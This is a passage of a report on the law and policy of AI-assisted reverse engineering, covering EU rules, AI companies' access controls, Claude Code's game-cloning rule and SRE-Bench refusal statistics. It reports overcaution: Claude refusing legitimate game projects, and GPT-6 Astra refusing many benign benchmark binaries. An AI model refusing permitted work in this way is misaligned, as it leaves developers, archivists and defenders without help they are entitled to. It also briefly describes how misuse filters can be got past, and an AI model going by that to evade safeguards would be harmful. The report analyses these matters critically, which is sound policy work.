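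EU law protects a program only if it is the author's own intellectual creation, so code written by an agent left to run alone probably has no more protection there than in the United States. In Britain, the copyright in a work without a human author belongs to whoever made the arrangements needed to create it, so Nadia might own new code that her second agent wrote.

Hosts have less freedom in the EU than they do in the United States under Cox v. Sony. Under the Digital Services Act, a host can lose its protection from liability if it learns of illegal material and does not act promptly. The software directive's rule on circumvention tools covers only those whose "sole intended purpose" is circumvention, which excludes any general-purpose model. But the 2001 directive that applies to video games is stricter, with a "primarily designed" test much like the American one.

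### What no court had decided by December 2026

Nadia could not afford a long lawsuit, and Take-Two showed that a publisher may drop one before judgment. These questions were therefore still open in both the United States and the European Union:

- Does a right to decompile a program extend to copies on an AI company's servers?
- May someone publish reconstructed source code that compiles to the original bytes, if the game is no longer on sale?
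- Is a user responsible when an agent breaks a lock without being told to?
- Does a model's earlier exposure to related code spoil a clean room, and who has to prove it?
- How much must a person contribute to own a program that an agent wrote?
- Can a general-purpose model, or some part of its training, count as a circumvention tool?
- Does information stop being a trade secret when an agent can extract it cheaply from a product on sale?

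## How AI developers restrict and grant access to reverse engineering, 2026

Until courts settle these questions, AI companies mostly decide for themselves which programs their models will help people decompile. In late October 2026, Anthropic instructed its coding agent, Claude Code, not to recreate existing games. About a week later, an employee acknowledged that the agent had resisted projects it should have built. Filters meant to stop cyberattacks also block lawful work. Almost a third of GPT-6 Astra's runs in SRE-Bench's public test produced nothing to grade, largely because the model refused.

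### Four kinds of control

A usage policy is part of the customer's contract. It lists forbidden uses, and the company can close the account of a customer who breaks it, usually after the misuse has happened.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before the user's input. The model has to interpret these instructions along with the rest of the text, so the same sentence can stop one project but not a very similar one.

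A misuse filter is separate software, often a smaller model, that scans requests and replies. It can block an answer that the main model would otherwise give.

Verified access relaxes the filters for people who have shown the company who they are.

Suppose a museum asks an agent to disable the licence check in a 1998 accounting program. The AI company's usage policy probably allows this if the law does. But a filter may classify it only as a request to defeat a protection check, and block it. A verified-access programme would help if the museum could join one, but AI companies have designed these programmes mainly for security professionals.

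### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google allow

The companies' general policies target harmful uses of reverse engineering more than the technique itself. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid malicious cyber activity and attempts to infringe others' intellectual property. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, bans malware and intellectual property violations but allows exceptions for educational or scientific purposes. When Anthropic tightened its policy in 2025, it said it would still support searching for vulnerabilities with the consent of the system's owner. All three companies also forbid customers from reverse engineering their AI services.

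AI developers differ more in how they give professionals extra access. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which individuals verify their identity and companies can enrol whole teams. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses less security work. OpenAI advertised the model's ability to analyse compiled software without the source code.

Anthropic offers one model as two products. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In April 2025, Google offered access on a smaller scale by opening Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, to selected organisations and professionals for research.

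Verified users may gain mostly permission to do reverse engineering, with little added capability. When Spence and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Cyber with safeguards off, it succeeded only about one percentage point more often than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. Cyber wrote about 40 percent more text per attempt and completed a slightly smaller share of the individual tasks. If the general-purpose model is almost as skilled, the restriction depends almost entirely on the filter, and someone who gets past the filter loses very little by not being verified.

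### Claude Code's rule against recreating games

Bhutia reports in *Why Anthropic Stopped Claude From Cloning Games* that many of the people making AI ports and mashups of games in autumn 2026 used Claude. One project, ArkWeb, combined two commercial games so players could swing through Batman's Gotham as Spider-Man.

An X user called Chasm then noticed a new instruction, which Anthropic's servers had apparently been sending to Claude Code since about 27 October. Parreno (2026) reproduced the wording in *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations*. The instruction allowed Claude to make original games, follow genre conventions, or work from the user's own designs and artwork, but not to build "a recreation of a specific existing game", even under another name. Chasm said users had no setting to turn the rule off.

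On 30 October Addy Osmani, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed on X that the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt on Opus 5.5. Osmani explained that using Claude to infringe intellectual property is against Anthropic's usage policy. *Anthropic may be cracking down on use of Claude* (Takahashi, 2026) reported that a company spokesperson referred the trade publication Game Developer to this post, so it was more than Osmani's personal opinion. Osmani also asked developers to send in cases where Claude had refused to help with their own work (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update*).

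Osmani confirmed in a post the rule, the product and model it covered, and the reason for it. The start date and the wording come from Chasm, but Osmani did not dispute them when replying to Chasm's post. Takahashi suggests that Anthropic may also have wanted to reduce its exposure to copyright claims, but Anthropic has not said so.

The most detailed complaint came from the owner of Conflict Simulations, which makes personalised digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) followed the case on Claude Code's public issue tracker. The owner reported that Claude was refusing the work and that Anthropic's support bot had said the policy applied to every customer without exception. Support later passed the case to staff, and the owner appealed.

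The developer's account leaves some doubt about what caused the refusals. Claude kept working after the rule was reportedly added to its prompt, and began refusing only when the developer asked it to check whether the rule affected the projects. It then continued to refuse in new sessions on the same code. One commenter suggested that Claude kept reading the earlier refusal in the project's saved notes or version history. If so, removing the rule from the prompt might not end the refusals.

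Another commenter thought the refusal was right unless the clients held the rights to the games. Owning a boxed wargame does not give someone the right to reproduce its map and artwork. But copyright does not protect the rules of play, so a digital version with new text and art could be lawful. Claude would have to know whether the developer was reproducing the original material or using only the rules.

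On 5 November, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* reported that when someone asks for a copy of an existing game, Claude now offers to build an original one in the same genre. Osmani acknowledged that Claude Code had been "pushing back on game projects it should have just built". This confirms that the rule had obstructed some legitimate work, though not that any particular complaint was justified. The change is modest, since it doesn't help a client who wants a digital version of an existing wargame.

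The rule did not end porting with Claude either. Grand Theft Auto VI came out three weeks after Osmani's first post, and the developer of Foxhound, an unofficial PC port of the game, reported using up a weekly Claude allowance on the port. Claude might not have classified porting existing code as building a recreation, or the developer might have used a version of Claude without the rule.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had presented a similar project as a success. *Era Online* (2026), a page for a talk at the company's developer conference, describes how one person used Claude to revive an online role-playing game from 1999. Claude explored the original game, built its own tools and then moved the game to modern software. Read literally, the October rule would have forbidden this unless the speaker owned the game, and the page does not identify the rights holder.

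### A copyright rule and a security filter

During the same weeks, developers complained about refusals that had little to do with cloning. Constantin describes two developers who triggered Claude Code's cybersecurity safeguards, one while writing anti-cheat code for a game and the other while seeking a security review of their own game.

Tom's Hardware also reported users' claims that Claude was blocking harmless reverse engineering, including work with the Reverse Engineer Anything project, which connects agents to disassemblers. Tom's Hardware had received such reports directly by 2 November, according to its article *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*. Osmani's confirmation does not cover these blocks. The two sentences that Chasm published do not mention decompilation, and the timing may be a coincidence.

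The remedy for a refusal depends on which control caused it. Someone stopped by the copyright rule needs to show that they own the design or that the rightholder agreed, while someone stopped by a security filter needs to show that they are allowed to test the system. A verification programme for security professionals might therefore help the anti-cheat developer, but it would not help Conflict Simulations.

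When Constantin wrote on 1 November, Anthropic had not mentioned the new rule in an official announcement or in Claude Code's changelog, which also made the problem harder to diagnose. A developer whose project stopped working had to learn the reason from a stranger's post and an employee's reply.

### What refusals cost a defender

SRE-Bench gives a rough measure of overblocking because its developers wrote all 262 binaries themselves, and refusing to analyse them protected nobody. Of GPT-6 Astra's 262 public runs, 81 were excluded from its score. Spence and colleagues attribute such exclusions to refusals and overlong conversations, but they describe Astra's refusals as frequent, and most of the overlong conversations involved Grok 4.5.

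Most of the gaps were in two types of program. The last column shows how often Astra fully succeeded in a single attempt in the separate test with safeguards off.

| Type of program | Binaries | Graded in the public test | Success with safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, compression and malware | 192 | 181 | 94% |
| Games | 64 | 0 | 68% |
| Firmware | 6 | 0 | 100% |

The firmware tasks include forging a login token and taking control of a chip, so it makes sense that a filter would flag them. It is much less clear why the dungeon games were flagged when at least 53 of the 64 simulated malware binaries were not. A request for a clean-up tool, as in the malware task, may sound more defensive than a request to trigger hidden behaviour in a game.

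Astra fully solved 149 runs. That is 82.3 percent of its graded runs, which shows how well the model does when it is allowed to work, but only 56.9 percent of all 262 runs, which is closer to what a customer would experience. A security team choosing a tool should use the lower figure, then check how often the model refuses its kind of work. On these results, a team that cleans up malware would rarely meet a refusal, but a hospital checking the firmware of its infusion pumps might get no help at all.

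Without refusals, and at the success rates from the runs with safeguards off, Astra would have solved about 44 of the 64 games and all six firmware binaries, bringing its total to about 199 of the 262, or 76 percent. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the runs with safeguards off used different agent software and had no budget limit.

Refusals also became more common as OpenAI's models improved. GPT-5.5 had no ungraded runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had eight, and Astra had 81. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 had six and the stronger Claude Fable 5.1 had 39. Companies have good reason to filter more capable models more strictly, but doing so gives defenders less reliable access to them.

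When Astra refuses a task, a defender can switch to another model. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six tasks on every firmware binary for which it received a grade, so an older public model from the same company could do what Astra refused to do. Sol took about five times as long per binary as Astra and cost about three times as much. An attacker can make the same switch, and the delay usually matters less to an attacker than to someone whose network is already infected.

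The benchmark does not measure how many harmful requests the filters stop, so researchers cannot use it alone to judge whether the filters' benefits outweigh these drawbacks. They would also have to test harmful requests, preferably by pairing each lawful request with an unlawful one for the same binary.

### Can a model tell a lawful purpose from an unlawful one?

An AI model often can't determine whether a reverse engineering request is legitimate, because the deciding facts are outside the conversation. The code of a licence check doesn't show whether the user bought the program, agreed not to reverse engineer it, has the maker's permission or will publish the result. The user can state a purpose, but a pirate can falsely claim to work for a museum.

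A better clue is whether the program is still on sale, which an agent can look up. It should easily distinguish a console game released two days ago from accounting software abandoned in 1998. Another is whether the user asks to hide the changes from the program's maker. An agent could use these clues to catch careless infringers and clear some archivists, but they would not help when a product is on sale and also has a flaw worth finding.

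If unlawful requests are rare, even a fairly accurate filter would block more lawful requests than unlawful ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are unlawful, and a filter blocks 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. It would block 90 unlawful requests and 495 lawful ones. Nobody has published the real rates for reverse engineering, so these numbers are only illustrative. A company could reduce the problem by asking users for more information before refusing a request, though a determined liar would answer convincingly.

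Software makers could try adding notices that forbid reverse engineering to their programs. The notices in SRE-Bench's programs did not work, but an AI company could train its models to obey them. Malware authors would then add such notices too, and the models would refuse to help victims analyze the malware.

### Models that nobody can switch off

An AI company's filters and instructions run on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained numbers that make it up, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the filters or train it further.

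In the public SRE-Bench test, the two Chinese open-weight models scored far below the leading closed models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fully solved two of the 262 binaries and averaged 0.85 out of six tasks per binary. GLM-5.2 solved none and averaged 0.21. On protected binaries, DeepSeek averaged 0.08 and GLM-5.2 scored zero on every one. Restrictions on the leading closed models therefore still limit what a person can do if they want to defeat strong protection and have no other access.

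That advantage may not last. DeepSeek's average was already close to GPT-5.5's 1.02, at a small fraction of the cost. OpenAI's models went from ten full solutions with GPT-5.5 to 149 with Astra in two steps. If open-weight models improve similarly, filters on commercial services will mainly affect people who prefer those services or whose employers require them.

Open-weight models also help defenders. Neither of the two tested refused anything, since all their runs were graded. A company can run one on its own machines, without sending a client's unreleased firmware to an AI developer. Any law that restricted these models to prevent piracy would take that option away from malware analysts too.

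### Proposals for better access rules

The owner of Conflict Simulations asked Anthropic to aim its rule at actual infringement and to let professionals verify themselves. They could show a contract with the rightholder for commissioned work, or a receipt or photograph of the disc for repair and preservation. American exemptions already require a lawfully acquired copy, so checking for one would apply an existing legal condition. But people who crack games can buy the one copy they need, and an honest owner of a second-hand disc may have no receipt. Proof of purchase is therefore weak evidence of purpose, and would work best for low-risk requests such as getting an old program to start.

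OpenAI and Anthropic both use credentials to grant access, through programmes for verified professionals. An employer or a record of reported flaws is harder to fake than a stated purpose. The main objection is that requiring credentials excludes capable amateurs. The owner who decompiled an app to control a litter box had no security credentials, and neither do many game preservationists. The American exemption for security research does not require any. Checking a person's credentials also does not check each task they carry out, so a company would still need to watch for misuse.

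Logs of what an agent did would let an AI company investigate abuse afterwards and block fewer requests in advance. They could also help a user show that a program written in a clean room was written without access to the original code. OpenAI has said that it may limit its more permissive security models for customers whose use it cannot see. But security firms often promise clients confidentiality, and thieves would want logs that describe unfixed flaws. Publishers could also seek the logs in court. Keeping the logs on the customer's own systems, with a way to detect later changes, would reduce the risks to confidentiality and the risk of theft.

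*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test AI models in good faith. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. The proposal concerns research on AI systems, but its idea of independent review would also suit disputed refusals. At present, a blocked developer depends on a support queue or an employee who reads messages on X. The objection is that malicious users would also claim good faith, so reviewers would need evidence and time.

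Lawmakers could go further and protect researchers by statute. Belgium already protects those who follow its reporting rules, and the British government says it is working on a legal defence. Such laws protect researchers from prosecution but do not oblige AI companies to help them. A legislature could encourage companies to help by shielding them from liability if they verify users and keep records, much as American law protects websites that respond to takedown notices. Publishers would probably object to losing the ability to sue wealthy companies. The incentive would also be weak in the United States, where Cox v. Sony already makes it hard to hold a provider liable for what its customers do.

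Companies could publish their rules and refusal rates before any law requires it. They may reasonably keep the details of a security filter secret, since attackers would study them, but that reason hardly applies to two sentences about games, which a user found and posted within days.
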